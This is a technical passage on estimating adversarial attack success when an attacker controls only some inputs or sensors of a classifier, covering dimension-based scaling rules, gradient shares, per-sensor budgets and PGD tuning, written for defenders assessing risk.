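An attack with budget $\varepsilon$ succeeds if this margin is at most $\varepsilon$, that is, if $|w \cdot x + b| \le \varepsilon \|w_V\|_q$. For a full-access attacker, $\|w\|_q$ replaces $\|w_V\|_q$ in this condition. Losing access to the other inputs therefore has the same effect as keeping full access and multiplying the budget by $\|w_V\|_q / \|w\|_q$.

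The toy car's score is $2c - l + 2r$, so the factor for a camera-only attacker under an $\ell_\infty$ budget is 2/5. If the score is 0.3, this attacker has to move the camera reading by 0.15, while a full-access attacker has to move each reading by only 0.06.

Now let chance decide which inputs the attacker gets. Each of the $n$ inputs has a probability of $d/n$ of falling in $V$. The quantity $\|w_V\|_q^q$ is a sum of one term, $|w_j|^q$, for each input in $V$, so on average it equals $d/n$ times the sum over all inputs:

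$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\|w_V\|_q^q}{\|w\|_q^q}\right] = \frac{d}{n}.$$

Godfrey and colleagues then take the $q$-th root of both sides to get the multiplier $(d/n)^{1/q}$.

That last step is exact only for $q = 1$, the $\ell_\infty$ case. For larger $q$, the root of an average is at least as large as the average of the roots, so the rule tends to overstate how much of the norm the attacker keeps. If an attacker controls one of the toy car's sensors, chosen at random, $\|w_V\|_2$ is 2, 1 or 2, which averages 1.67. The rule gives $3 \times \sqrt{1/3} = 1.73$, about 4 per cent too high.

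The error can be far larger when a few inputs dominate. If one input out of 500 had all the weight, an attacker who controls 50 random inputs would control that one a tenth of the time, so the average would be a tenth of the full norm, while the rule gives 0.316 of it. If all the weights have the same size, every draw gives exactly $(d/n)^{1/q}$ of the full norm. The close agreement under $\ell_2$ budgets therefore suggests that the three image classifiers spread their sensitivity over many pixels.

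The rule also uses an average in place of the weights that the attacker actually draws, which makes it approximate for every norm, including $\ell_\infty$. Suppose the toy car's score is 0.19 and the attacker can change one random sensor's reading by 0.1. On average this shifts the score by 0.167, so the rule predicts failure. But the attack succeeds whenever the attacker draws the camera or the radar, which happens two times in three.

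With thousands of inputs, such luck largely cancels out. A lemma in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* bounds the attacker's bad luck in the $\ell_2$ case. For an input the size of an ImageNet photograph and a uniformly random subspace with 10 per cent of its dimensions, the rule gives a multiplier of 0.316, and the lemma implies that at least 99.8 per cent of draws contain 0.306 or more of the gradient's length.

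For norms other than $\ell_2$, the derivation also needs $V$ to consist of whole coordinates, such as individual pixel values. Rotating a change preserves its Euclidean length but can alter its largest entry, so the same $\ell_\infty$ budget allows different changes in a tilted subspace. This matters for the objects discussed earlier that alter a camera image and a LiDAR scan together, since their subspace is tilted across both sensors.

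### Deep networks are not linear

A calculation about a linear score may also describe a deep network if the network behaves almost linearly near a given input. Godfrey and colleagues see their results as support for the view that networks do behave this way and that adversarial examples are a by-product. Goodfellow and colleagues had argued for that view partly because attacks that need very little computation work. Their fast gradient sign method takes a single step in the direction that would be best if the network were linear, and one of their networks misclassified 89.4 per cent of the resulting images.

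*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation more directly. Many networks divide the input space into regions and are exactly linear within each one. If the explanation held strictly, an image and its adversarial version would lie in the same region. The paper found that they lie in different regions, and that the network was markedly less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. It concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation.

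The scaling rule can still hold despite that result, because it only requires the attacker's share of the network's total sensitivity to stay roughly constant on the way to the decision boundary. The total sensitivity can change from region to region, so the network doesn't have to be strictly linear.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, had already shown that the same law can hold for a curved boundary under $\ell_2$ budgets. They proved that the smallest successful change within a random subspace is about $\sqrt{n/d}$ times the smallest successful change overall. In the setting they plot for a linear classifier, the bounds come within about 15 per cent of that value once the subspace has at least 250 dimensions. An attacker who controls a random 1 per cent of the dimensions would need a change ten times as large, which Fawzi and colleagues note may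 still be too small to see in a complex image. An attacker limited to a single random direction would need a change about 388 times as large for an ImageNet photograph, which explains why random noise rarely fools a classifier that a tiny deliberate change can defeat.

Their proof for non-linear classifiers requires the boundary to be flat enough, and the curvature it allows shrinks in proportion to $d/n$. An attacker who controls few dimensions has to travel further to reach the boundary, which gives the boundary more room to bend away. The rule therefore has less theoretical support when the attacker controls a very small share of the dimensions. Fawzi and colleagues found that their estimates closely matched several deep image classifiers. Godfrey and colleagues extended the result to other norms and connected it to success rates, which defenders usually measure.

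### What other theories predict

Godfrey and colleagues compared their results with several earlier theories that imply a relation between success, budget and dimension. From the analysis by Goodfellow and colleagues, they derived an effective budget of $\varepsilon\, d/n$ under $\ell_\infty$, since each input contributes, on average, the same amount to the shift in a linear score.

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) shows that, for every $\ell_p$ norm, a small attack with budget $\varepsilon$ raises the loss by about $\varepsilon$ times the $\ell_q$ norm of the loss gradient. Restricting the gradient to the attacker's inputs gives the multiplier $(d/n)^{1/q}$ again. These predictions agree with each other wherever they overlap, and also with Fawzi and colleagues, so the experiment does not favour one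 over the others.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected Goodfellow and colleagues on a related point that is easy to confuse with the scaling rule. Goodfellow and colleagues expected vulnerability to grow in proportion to the input size $n$. But designers normally give a network smaller initial weights when each unit has more inputs, scaling them by $1/\sqrt{n}$, so vulnerability grows only as $\sqrt{n}$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved this for networks before training. They found the same growth in trained networks when they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels a side, although strong enough training against attacks removed it.

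The $\sqrt{n}$ law compares networks trained with different numbers of inputs, whereas the scaling rule applies to restricting an attacker's access to an existing network. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, retraining the model with a tenth as many inputs would make it about 3.2 times less sensitive under the $\sqrt{n}$ law. Cutting the attacker off from nine tenths of the existing model's inputs would make the attack ten times weaker, because the remaining weights stay the same. The scaling rule therefore does not predict the effect of removing a sensor and retraining the model.

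One theoretical result seems to contradict this. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) proved that under certain conditions most inputs have an adversarial example nearby, whatever the classifier. Godfrey and colleagues interpret the result as predicting an effective budget of $\varepsilon\, d^{\,1/2 - 1/\min(2,p)}$. The exponent is zero for both $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$, so an attacker who controls ten pixels would do as well as one who controls all of them. The experiments found something very different.

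The conflict is weaker than it looks. Shafahi and colleagues derived a minimum for the share of vulnerable inputs, and a minimum that doesn't vary with dimension is compatible with an actual rate that does. For $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ the minimum is

$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon},$$

where $U$ is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere in the input space. Dimension can also enter through $U$. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real image classes occupy a share of the input space that shrinks exponentially as resolution rises, so $U$ grows exponentially. The minimum can then fall below zero, at which point it places no constraint on the success rate. Attacks on the whole image nevertheless became easier at higher resolution in their experiments, and they leave open whether the cause lies in geometry, the data or the design of the networks.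 Godfrey and colleagues likewise stop short of calling the theorem inconsistent with their data, since its purpose was to show that adversarial examples are common and not to predict a success rate.

### Why the $\ell_1$ norm breaks the rule

An $\ell_1$ budget limits the sum of the absolute changes. Its dual exponent is infinite, so the multiplier $(d/n)^{1/q}$ becomes $(d/n)^0 = 1$. Taken literally, the rule implies that losing access to inputs never weakens the attacker.

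The derivation fails here because $\|w_V\|_\infty$ is the largest weight among the attacker's inputs, and the averaging argument works only for sums. Under an $\ell_1$ budget, the best attack on a linear model puts the whole budget on the most sensitive input. The result therefore depends on whether the attacker controls that input or one nearly as sensitive. An attacker with half of the inputs usually will, but an attacker with five inputs out of 500 may have only much less sensitive ones.

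Godfrey and colleagues tried a different multiplier, the ratio between the largest weight one would expect among $d$ inputs and the largest among $n$. Assuming that the weights follow a normal distribution, they estimated it as

$$\frac{F^{-1}(1 - 1/d)}{F^{-1}(1 - 1/n)},$$

where $F$ is the cumulative distribution of the absolute value of a standard normal variable. For 50 inputs out of 500, this comes to $2.33/3.09$, or about 0.75. An attacker would lose only a quarter of the effective budget along with nine tenths of the inputs.

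On MNIST, the curves for subspaces with more than about a tenth of the dimensions came together without scaling, as expected from a multiplier near 1. The new multiplier worked tolerably for the smallest subspaces but overcorrected for somewhat larger ones. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, some curves turned downwards at the highest budgets. The best possible attack cannot get worse as its budget grows, so PGD was probably failing to find it. A version of PGD that changed only the most sensitive input at each step also struggled at large budgets and failed on ImageNet, perhaps because 16 such steps can change at most 16 of the 150,528 inputs. A defender facing an $\ell_1$ attacker therefore has no reliable shortcut and should attack the restricted inputs directly.

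### Making the estimate

For $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ budgets, the defender first puts all inputs on a common scale, since a full-access test applies one budget to everything. The defender then runs full-access PGD at many budgets and plots the success rate against $\varepsilon$. Finally, the defender counts the inputs that the attacker controls, multiplies the attacker's budget by $(d/n)^{1/q}$, and reads the success rate from the curve at that scaled budget.

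In Godfrey and colleagues' case, $d/n = 50/500 = 0.1$. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.08 therefore becomes an effective budget of $0.08 \times 0.1 = 0.008$, and an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.0 becomes $1.0 \times \sqrt{0.1} = 0.316$. The attacker loses less under $\ell_2$ because the whole joint budget can go to the inputs the attacker controls. The table shows where to read the full-access curve for these two budgets at several levels of access.

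| Inputs controlled, out of 500 | Where to read the curve for an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.08 | Where to read the curve for an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.08 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 0.447 |
| 50 | 0.008 | 0.316 |
| 5 | 0.0008 | 0.1 |

Suppose a model with 95 per cent clean accuracy gets 98 per cent of inputs wrong under a full-access attack at 0.08, 40 per cent at 0.016 and 20 per cent at 0.008. The estimated error rate is then 20 per cent for an attacker with 50 inputs and 40 per cent for one with 100. A defender who tested only at 0.08 would have measured 98 per cent, which is little use for estimating the risk from either attacker.

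The test therefore has to include budgets far smaller than the attacker's. Spacing them evenly on a logarithmic scale works well, because multiplying the budget by a constant then shifts the curve sideways without changing its shape. Measuring more points where the curve is steep also helps. In this example, a defender who counts 100 inputs instead of 50 doubles the estimate.

By the same rule, an attacker who controls 50 of the 500 inputs needs ten times the $\ell_\infty$ budget, or 3.2 times the $\ell_2$ budget, to match one with full access. Limiting access gives some protection if the larger change would be easy to notice, but much less than the drop from 500 inputs to 50 suggests if a change ten times as large would still pass for ordinary sensor noise.

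### Errors that spoil the curve

A badly tuned attack can distort the full-access curve. Godfrey and colleagues found that with some standard step sizes, PGD never reached the edge of its budget. A run labelled $\varepsilon = 0.008$ might have tested perturbations only up to 0.004. The measured success rate is then too low, and so is every estimate read from the curve.

They chose their step size by treating the attack as a random walk. If $T$ steps of length $\eta$ point in unrelated directions, they carry the attack a distance of about $\eta\sqrt{T}$, and not $\eta T$. To cover a distance $\varepsilon$, the step has to be at least $\varepsilon/\sqrt{T}$. Godfrey and colleagues doubled this to be safe, which gives for an $\ell_2$ budget

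$$\eta = \frac{2\varepsilon}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

With their 16 steps, each step is half the budget. Under $\ell_\infty$, the dimension matters too, because the attack reaches the edge of its budget as soon as any one input has moved by $\varepsilon$. With more inputs, it is more likely that at least one of them has wandered that far, so a smaller step will do:

$$\eta = \frac{2\varepsilon}{\sqrt{T}\;\Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/d)},$$

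where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution. With 16 steps, this gives $0.17\varepsilon$ for 500 inputs and $0.24\varepsilon$ for 50. A defender who tunes PGD for full access and then reuses the setting on 50 inputs would be taking steps about 30 per cent smaller than the formula recommends.

Godfrey and colleagues assume that successive PGD steps are independent, which they say is almost certainly false but useful for a rough calculation. The $\ell_\infty$ formula also assumes that $d$ is large, and for $d = 2$ it gives an infinite step. Whatever the step size, the defender can check it by recording the size of each final change. If most are well below $\varepsilon$, the defender should try larger steps or more of them before trusting the curve.

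Clipping also reduces the size of a change. Pixel values have to stay between 0 and 1, so PGD cuts off anything outside that range. A pixel at 0.97 can rise by only 0.03, whatever the budget. This has little effect on a full-access run with a budget of 0.008, but that run may represent a much larger change to fewer inputs. Under the rule, an attacker with 1 per cent of the inputs and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.8 is equivalent to a full-access attacker with a budget of 0.008. Most pixels cannot move by 0.8 in the harmful direction, so the real attacker will tend to do worse than the estimate. Increasing the budget can't make up for limited access indefinitely, because no pixel can move by more than 1, which limits the effective budget to 0.01 for an attacker with 1 per cent of the inputs.

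Godfrey and colleagues count all errors, so the curve also starts at the model's clean error rate, which is about 27 per cent for ImageNet and 8 per cent for CIFAR-10. Scaling the budget does not remove these errors. If the ImageNet curve is at 40 per cent at the effective budget, then by the conversion formula given earlier, the attack has changed only about 18 per cent of the previously right answers to wrong ones. In the made-up example above, the same formula lowers the estimate for 50 inputs from 20 per cent to about 16 per cent.

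The floor also makes the evidence for the rule look a little stronger than it is. All the curves for one model start from the same clean error rate, and those that reach complete success end at the same ceiling, so they must agree at both ends. The rule is really tested only on the steep part in between. The curves mostly agree there, although the ImageNet experiment had only eight budgets to trace it with.

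### What nobody has yet tested

Godfrey and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only image classifiers and random subspaces, and that most attackers who restrict themselves to a subspace choose it carefully. A real modality is a fixed block of inputs rather than a random subspace, and the model may be unusually sensitive or insensitive to it. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* links a modality's vulnerability to the values of its features and their gradients, which a count of dimensions does not measure.

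A brief search of the literature up to December 2026 found no later test of the rule on real modalities, although one may exist. The most promising candidate was *Impact of architecture on robustness and interpretability of multispectral deep neural networks* (Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues, 2023), which used images that add bands such as near-infrared to the usual three colours. It measured how much different fusion models relied on each band and how well they performed when one or more bands were corrupted. But the corruptions imitated natural faults and were not optimised against the model, so the results have no bearing on the scaling rule.

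The closest work on controlling a fraction of the dimensions concerns language models. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) examines an attacker who can change some of a model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token (a fragment of text), and who tries to dictate the exact text that follows. In models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the number of output tokens the attacker could dictate grew in proportion to the number of input tokens whose activations the attacker could change. Controlling a fraction of each token's activations had the same effect as controlling all the activations of proportionally fewer tokens, so controlling half the activations of two tokens was about as effective as controlling all the activations of one.

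This matters for multimodal systems because, as Fort points out, some models insert images directly as activations among those of the text. It also supports the idea that an attacker's control depends on how many dimensions they can change. But Fort's law has no perturbation budget and describes how much text the attacker can dictate, not how often a classifier errs, so it cannot show whether the multiplier $(d/n)^{1/q}$ holds outside image classification. A defender who has the model can settle the question for that system by attacking each modality directly and comparing the results with the scaled estimates.

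## Correcting the estimate for a real sensor

The scaling rule in the previous section is based on the number of inputs the attacker controls, which can be misleading when those inputs make up a whole sensor instead of a random sample. The size of the model's gradient over those inputs shows how sensitive the model is to them, and a defender can compute it without running an attack.

### From counting inputs to weighing them

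The previous section showed that, for a linear classifier, restricting the attacker to the inputs in $V$ has the same effect as multiplying the budget by $\|w_V\|_q / \|w\|_q$. This result doesn't assume that $V$ is random, so it also holds when $V$ is the set of inputs from a sensor.

In a deep network, the gradient takes the place of the weights. Let $g(x)$ be the score gap, meaning the correct class's score minus that of a rival class. The gradient share of $V$ at the input $x$ is

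$$s_V(x) = \frac{\|\nabla_V\, g(x)\|_q}{\|\nabla g(x)\|_q},$$

where $\nabla_V$ keeps only the attacker's inputs. If the network is close to linear around $x$, an attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ inside $V$ does about as well as a full-access attacker with budget $s_V \varepsilon$.

The dimension count is what remains of this formula after averaging. Godfrey and colleagues split the ratio into two factors, which in the present notation gives

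$$s_V = \left(\frac{d}{n}\right)^{1/q} \left(\frac{\text{mean of } |\partial_j g|^q \text{ over the attacker's inputs}}{\text{mean of } |\partial_j g|^q \text{ over all inputs}}\right)^{1/q}.$$

If the attacker's inputs are a large random sample, the two means are usually similar and the second factor is close to 1. For a sensor, the second factor can take almost any value. Testing on more scenes doesn't bring it closer to 1, because the attacker controls the same block of inputs in every scene.

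The toy car's score is $2c - l + 2r$. The count gives each of its three sensors a factor of 0.33 under $\ell_\infty$ and 0.58 under $\ell_2$. The gradient shares under the same two norms are 0.4 and 0.67 for the camera, and 0.2 and 0.33 for LiDAR.

The shares of all the modalities, each raised to the power $q$, add up to 1. Under $\ell_\infty$, the shares themselves add up to 1, so a camera with a share of 0.9 leaves only 0.1 for everything else. Under $\ell_2$, their squares add up to 1, so two sensors can each have a share of 0.71, and an attacker who loses control of either one keeps most of the effective budget.

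### A small sensor that matters and a large image that doesn't

For example, a model might take an image and a sensor reading as inputs. The image has 150,528 numbers, the size of an ImageNet photograph, and the score gap has a gradient of size 1 with respect to each of them. The sensor supplies 1,000 numbers, each with a gradient of size 50. An attacker who controls the sensor controls 0.66 per cent of the input numbers.

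Under $\ell_\infty$, the sensor's gradient norm is $1{,}000 \times 50 = 50{,}000$ and the image's is 150,528, so the sensor's share is $50{,}000 / 200{,}528$, or about 0.25. Under $\ell_2$, the sensor's norm is $50\sqrt{1{,}000} = 1{,}581$ and the image's is 388. The norm over all inputs is 1,628, so the sensor's share is 0.97. The count therefore understates this attacker's effective budget by a factor of 38 under $\ell_\infty$ and 12 under $\ell_2$.

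The opposite error, overestimating the attacker's influence, is just as easy to make. If the sensor stays the same but the model nearly ignores the image, so that each number in the image has a gradient of only 0.001, an attacker who controls the image has almost no influence despite controlling more than 99 per cent of the inputs.

| What the attacker controls | Dimension factor, $\ell_\infty$ | Gradient share, $\ell_\infty$ | Dimension factor, $\ell_2$ | Gradient share, $\ell_2$ |
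|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor (gradient 50 per number, image 1) | 0.0066 | 0.25 | 0.081 | 0.97 |
| Image in the same model | 0.993 | 0.75 | 0.997 | 0.24 |
| Image the model nearly ignores (0.001 per number) | 0.993 | 0.003 | 0.997 | 0.0002 |

If an attacker who controls the sensor has an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.08, the count gives an effective budget of 0.0005 and the gradient share gives 0.02. The invented error curve from the previous section has error rates of 5 per cent on clean data, 40 per cent at a budget of 0.016 and 98 per cent at 0.08. If the model followed that curve, the predicted error rate would be barely above 5 per cent using the count and over 40 per cent using the gradient share.

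The share also gives a sensible answer under $\ell_1$, where the dimension rule fails. With $q = \infty$, it divides the largest gradient in the block by the largest gradient in the whole input. In the first model, this ratio is 1 for the sensor and 0.02 for the image. Good $\ell_1$ attacks are still hard to find with PGD, so a defender would have trouble measuring the full-access curve that the share is supposed to rescale.

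All these figures depend on the choice of units, as the toy car's LiDAR weight does. Multiplying every sensor reading by 50 and adjusting the weights to match would reduce the gradient to 1 and the $\ell_\infty$ share to 0.0066. A gradient share is therefore meaningful only when the budgets are on a common scale.

### A measured case with sound and images

Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, tested a classifier that was much more vulnerable to changes in sound than to changes in images. It passes images and sound through separate networks, then adds their contributions to each class score. On Kinetics-Sounds, a collection of video clips with sound, it classified 64.3 per cent of clips correctly. PGD with an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.0 reduced accuracy to 61.6 per cent when it changed only the images, and to 11.0 per cent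 when it changed only the sound.

They explain the gap with a lower bound on the change that a single-modality attacker needs. For modality $m$, the bound is

$$\|\delta_m\|_2 \ge \frac{g(x)}{c_m \tau_m}.$$

Here $c_m$ is the weight that the final layer puts on the modality's features, and $\tau_m$ is the fastest rate at which those features can shift the decision as the input changes. The numerator is the same for both modalities, so their bounds differ only in the product $c_m \tau_m$, which is a worst-case version of the gradient norm over the block. The bound for an attack on both modalities has $\sqrt{(c_1\tau_1)^2 + (c_2\tau_2)^2}$ in the denominator, so dividing one bound by the other gives a worst-case version of the $\ell_2$ gradient share. Yang, Wei and colleagues argue that training tends to enlarge $c_m$ for whichever modality is easiest to learn from, whether or not it is easy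 to attack. But a budget of 1.0 may not mean the same thing for a soundtrack as for an image, so part of the gap may come from the difference in units.

Removing a modality and measuring the loss of accuracy is not a reliable way to estimate the risk from an attack on it. In the same experiments, the classifier scored 48.0 per cent without images and 23.0 per cent without sound. Removing sound therefore reduced accuracy about 2.5 times as much as removing images, but attacking sound reduced it 20 times as much as attacking images. Removal only takes away what the modality contributed, while an attacker alters the input to do the most harm. Yang, Wei and colleagues' classifier did worse with manipulated sound than with none.

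Gradient size doesn't measure a modality's usefulness either. *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) makes this point about training methods that use the gradients of each modality's parameters, where a large gradient may mean that the modality is learning something useful or only oscillating because of noise. A similar caution applies to gradients with respect to inputs, although they are a different quantity. A sensor can have a high share, meaning that small changes to its input affect the decision a lot, and still add little to accuracy.

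### Giving each sensor its own budget

The problem with units disappears if each modality keeps its own budget $\varepsilon_m$. For a small change, the score gap becomes approximately

$$g(x + \delta) \approx g(x) + \sum_m \nabla_{x_m} g(x) \cdot \delta_m.$$

Because the budgets are separate, the attacker can minimise each term on its own, and the most that modality $m$ can take off the gap is $\varepsilon_m \|\nabla_{x_m} g(x)\|_q$. If the attacker controls the modalities in a set $A$, the attack succeeds to first order when

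$$\sum_{m \in A} \varepsilon_m \,\|\nabla_{x_m} g(x)\|_q > g(x).$$

Each modality can have its own norm, with the matching $q$. Each product is also free of units, because multiplying a sensor's readings by 50 multiplies its budget by 50 and divides its gradient by 50. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues applied the same first-order argument to the whole input with one budget. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* uses a similar sum over encoded features when training a model.

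Suppose the toy car's score is 0.35, and the attacker can change the camera reading by 0.05, the LiDAR distance by three metres (0.3 in the car's units) and the radar reading by 0.1. Multiplying each change by the sensor's weight gives 0.1 for the camera, 0.3 for LiDAR and 0.2 for radar. No single sensor reaches 0.35, and neither do the camera and radar together, at 0.3. LiDAR combined with either of the others does. A defender who can secure only one sensor should therefore choose LiDAR, although it has the smallest weight in the score.

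In the earlier example with the large image and the small sensor, an attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.01 can move the score gap three times as far through the image as through the sensor. If the attacker can change each sensor value by 0.1 while the image budget stays at 0.01, attacking the sensor moves the gap 3.3 times as far as attacking the image.

*Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (2021) also lets the budget vary between inputs. It uses a weighted norm that gives each feature its own limit, and can mask features that an attacker can't change. It also considers larger limits for features that are more closely related to the right answer. That may be a good way to train a model, but a risk assessment should set the limits by what the attacker can do, since the attacker may not have access to the informative features.

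A weighted $\ell_2$ norm still gives the attacker a single budget shared across the sensors. The toy car's three products would combine as $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2} = 0.37$, whereas with separate budgets they add up to 0.6. The sum is the right choice for an attacker who can reach each sensor independently.

A model with more than two classes has a score gap for each rival class, and the attack succeeds if the condition holds for any of them. The nearest rival may depend on which sensors the attacker controls. An attacker with full access might find it easiest to turn "truck" into "bus", while one who controls only the camera might find "billboard" easier. Computing the gradient only for the overall nearest rival would miss the attack toward "billboard".

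A single object that affects several sensors needs a small adjustment. The attacker controls the object's features $s$, and the matrices $J$ introduced earlier describe how each sensor responds. If $\varepsilon_s$ limits the change to the object, the condition for camera and LiDAR becomes

$$\varepsilon_s \left\| J_{\text{camera}}^{\top} \nabla_{\text{camera}}\, g + J_{\text{LiDAR}}^{\top} \nabla_{\text{LiDAR}}\, g \right\|_q > g(x).$$

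The two effects add up before the norm applies, so they can reinforce each other or cancel. If one adjustment to the object raises the toy car's camera and LiDAR readings by one unit each, the score changes by $2 - 1 = 1$. If the adjustment still raises the camera reading by one unit but lowers the LiDAR reading by one, the score changes by $2 + 1 = 3$. Treating the sensors as separately controlled gives an estimated change of 3 in both cases.

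### Random subspaces and curved boundaries

How far can a defender trust a calculation that treats the network as linear? For random subspaces and $\ell_2$ budgets, Fawzi and colleagues put limits on the error of their $\sqrt{n/d}$ rule. Let $r$ be the margin with full access and $r_V$ the margin within a random $d$-dimensional subspace. A linear classifier with $C$ classes then satisfies

$$\sqrt{\zeta_1}\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{d}} \;\le\; \frac{r_V}{r} \;\le\; \sqrt{\zeta_2}\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{d}}$$

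with probability above $1 - 2(C+1)\tau$. The constants $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ depend on $d$ and on the chosen $\tau$, but not on $n$. With $\tau = 0.05$, both lie between 0.8 and 1.3 once $d$ reaches 250. For an attacker who controls a random 1 per cent of the dimensions, the tenfold change mentioned earlier then becomes a range of 8.9 to 11.4 times.

The guarantee at that setting is weaker than it appears, because the chance of failure adds up over the classes. The guaranteed probability is 70 per cent for two classes, and the formula gives no guarantee for ten. Lowering $\tau$ to 0.001 gives a probability of about 98 per cent for ten classes and, for $d = 250$, widens the range only to between 8.5 and 12.2 times.

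Fawzi and colleagues tested the rule on four image classifiers with 1,000 images each, using subspaces with between a quarter and a hundredth of the input's dimensions. On average, the measured margin was 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted one. This ratio varied more from image to image when the subspace had few dimensions. With a hundredth of the dimensions, its standard deviation was 0.34 for MNIST digits, where the subspace has only about eight dimensions, and 0.08 for a large network on ImageNet.

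All four classifiers have curved boundaries, so the theorem for linear classifiers doesn't cover them. For curved boundaries, Fawzi and colleagues define the curvature $\kappa$ by fitting the largest possible ball against the boundary from either side. They take the smallest radius that this gives anywhere along the boundary, and $\kappa$ is its inverse. The rule then holds, with somewhat looser constants of 0.875 and 1.45 in front of the two bounds, if

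$$\kappa\, r \le \frac{0.2}{\zeta_2} \cdot \frac{d}{n}.$$

The radius has to be more than $5n/d$ times the margin. That is 50 times for an attacker who controls a tenth of the dimensions and 500 times for one who controls a hundredth.

The factor $d/n$ arises because a restricted attacker has to travel farther. A surface with radius $R$ bends away from its tangent by about $\ell^2 / 2R$ over a distance $\ell$, so travelling $\sqrt{n/d}$ times as far makes the bend $n/d$ times as large.

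For a real sensor, the same reasoning suggests that the effect of curvature grows roughly as $1/s^2$, because an attacker with a small $\ell_2$ share $s$ has to travel $1/s$ times the full-access margin. With a share of 0.97, the attacker moves almost straight toward the boundary, and the estimate should be about as good as the full-access measurement. With a share of 0.08, curvature has around 150 times as much effect. The gradient share is therefore most reliable for the most dangerous sensors, and a very low share is weak evidence of safety.

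Because $\kappa$ is hard to estimate directly in so many dimensions, Fawzi and colleagues drew two-dimensional slices through the boundaries of three classifiers. The curves were nearly flat except where the regions of three classes met. For one of the classifiers, the curvature in the slice was small enough to satisfy the condition even with a thousandth of the dimensions, but a flat slice doesn't prove the boundary is flat in every direction.

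They also tried a nonrandom subspace, built from copies of a few words at different positions and sizes. It had 1/228 of the image's dimensions, and the change needed was still invisible. They suggest that the theory roughly holds for subspaces that are statistically similar to random ones. A sensor block may not be, so its share needs to be measured.

### Subspaces that line up with the gradient

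*Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* generalizes from random subspaces to any subspace $V$ that contains enough of the gradient. It calls $V$ adversarially viable at level $\alpha$ if the $\ell_2$ gradient share is at least $\alpha$ on all but a small fraction $\rho$ of inputs. A random subspace is viable at a level just below $\sqrt{d/n}$, which recovers the dimension rule.

An attacker can do much better by choosing directions that the gradients have in common. The method collects the gradient directions for many inputs and computes their covariance matrix, whose leading eigenvectors are the directions in which the gradients mostly point. If the $k$ largest eigenvalues sum to $S_k$ (all of them sum to at most 1), the subspace they define is viable at any level $\alpha < \sqrt{S_k}$, with

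$$\rho = \frac{1 - S_k}{1 - \alpha^2}.$$

If ten directions out of 784 account for 0.9 of the total, at least 87 per cent of inputs have a share of 0.5 or more in the subspace those directions span. The share in a random ten-dimensional subspace would be about 0.11. The paper's experiments used two small networks with simulated data and one that told handwritten zeros from eights. The largest eigenvalue was far bigger than the rest. As the budget increased, a single direction computed from 1,000 examples fooled the models on a rapidly growing proportion of separate test inputs.

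A sensor's block of inputs can be viable too, without anybody having chosen it for that purpose. The paper turns viability into a lower bound on the fooling rate. It considers two classes and an attacker who wants to move inputs from one to the other. All but a fraction $\gamma$ of those inputs must have a gradient of size at least $\beta$, and the gradient may change by at most $K$ per unit of distance. Then

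$$\text{fooling rate} \;\ge\; P\!\left(\text{margin} \le \frac{\alpha\varepsilon}{2}\right) - \rho - \gamma \qquad \text{for } \varepsilon \le \frac{\alpha\beta}{K}.$$

The margin here is the score divided by the size of its gradient, so we can estimate both from held-out data. The attacker's effective budget is at least half of what the linear calculation gives. The limit on $\varepsilon$ is necessary because an attacker confined to one line may miss the target region, however large the budget, if that region is a ball, for instance.

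A second version of the theorem covers networks whose gradient changes by at most $\theta$ within the attacker's reach. The proof gives an effective share of $\alpha - \theta/\beta$. (The printed theorem omits a factor of $\alpha$, without which every subspace would be as good as full access for a linear model.) This formula can be used to test whether to trust a measured share. If the gradient changes by up to a tenth of its length within the budget, a sensor with a share of 0.97 keeps an effective share of at least 0.87, but the bound for a sensor with a share of 0.08 is negative and guarantees nothing.

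At the other extreme, $V$ can be at right angles to the gradient, which makes the share zero. A change within $V$ can still reverse the decision if the boundary is curved. For example, if a model's score is $1 - c^2$ and the camera reading is $c = 0$, the gradient is zero, but moving $c$ past $1$ or $-1$ reverses the decision. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* states that no change within $V$ brings the input closer to the boundary when the share is zero, which is true for a flat boundary but not in general. The paper also proves an upper limit on the fooling rate, $P(\text{margin} \le \tilde\alpha\varepsilon)$ for a subspace whose share never exceeds $\tilde\alpha$, but only for convex score functions. Deep networks generally don't have those, so a low gradient share doesn't prove that an attack will fail.

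### Computing the share on held-out data

A defender should measure gradients on inputs that the model has not trained on. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradients were much larger on test images than on training images. As training continued, gradients shrank on the training images and grew on the test images. They grew considerably as the model gained its last few points of accuracy, so a defender should measure them again after any further training.

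For each input that the model classifies correctly, the defender computes the score gap to each plausible rival class and the gradient of that gap. One backward pass gives the gradient for every modality at once. After multiplying each modality's part of the gradient by that modality's budget, the defender can check the first-order condition for any combination of sensors. The share of inputs that satisfy the condition is the estimated success rate. If the rate should count all errors, the defender adds back the inputs that the model already got wrong.

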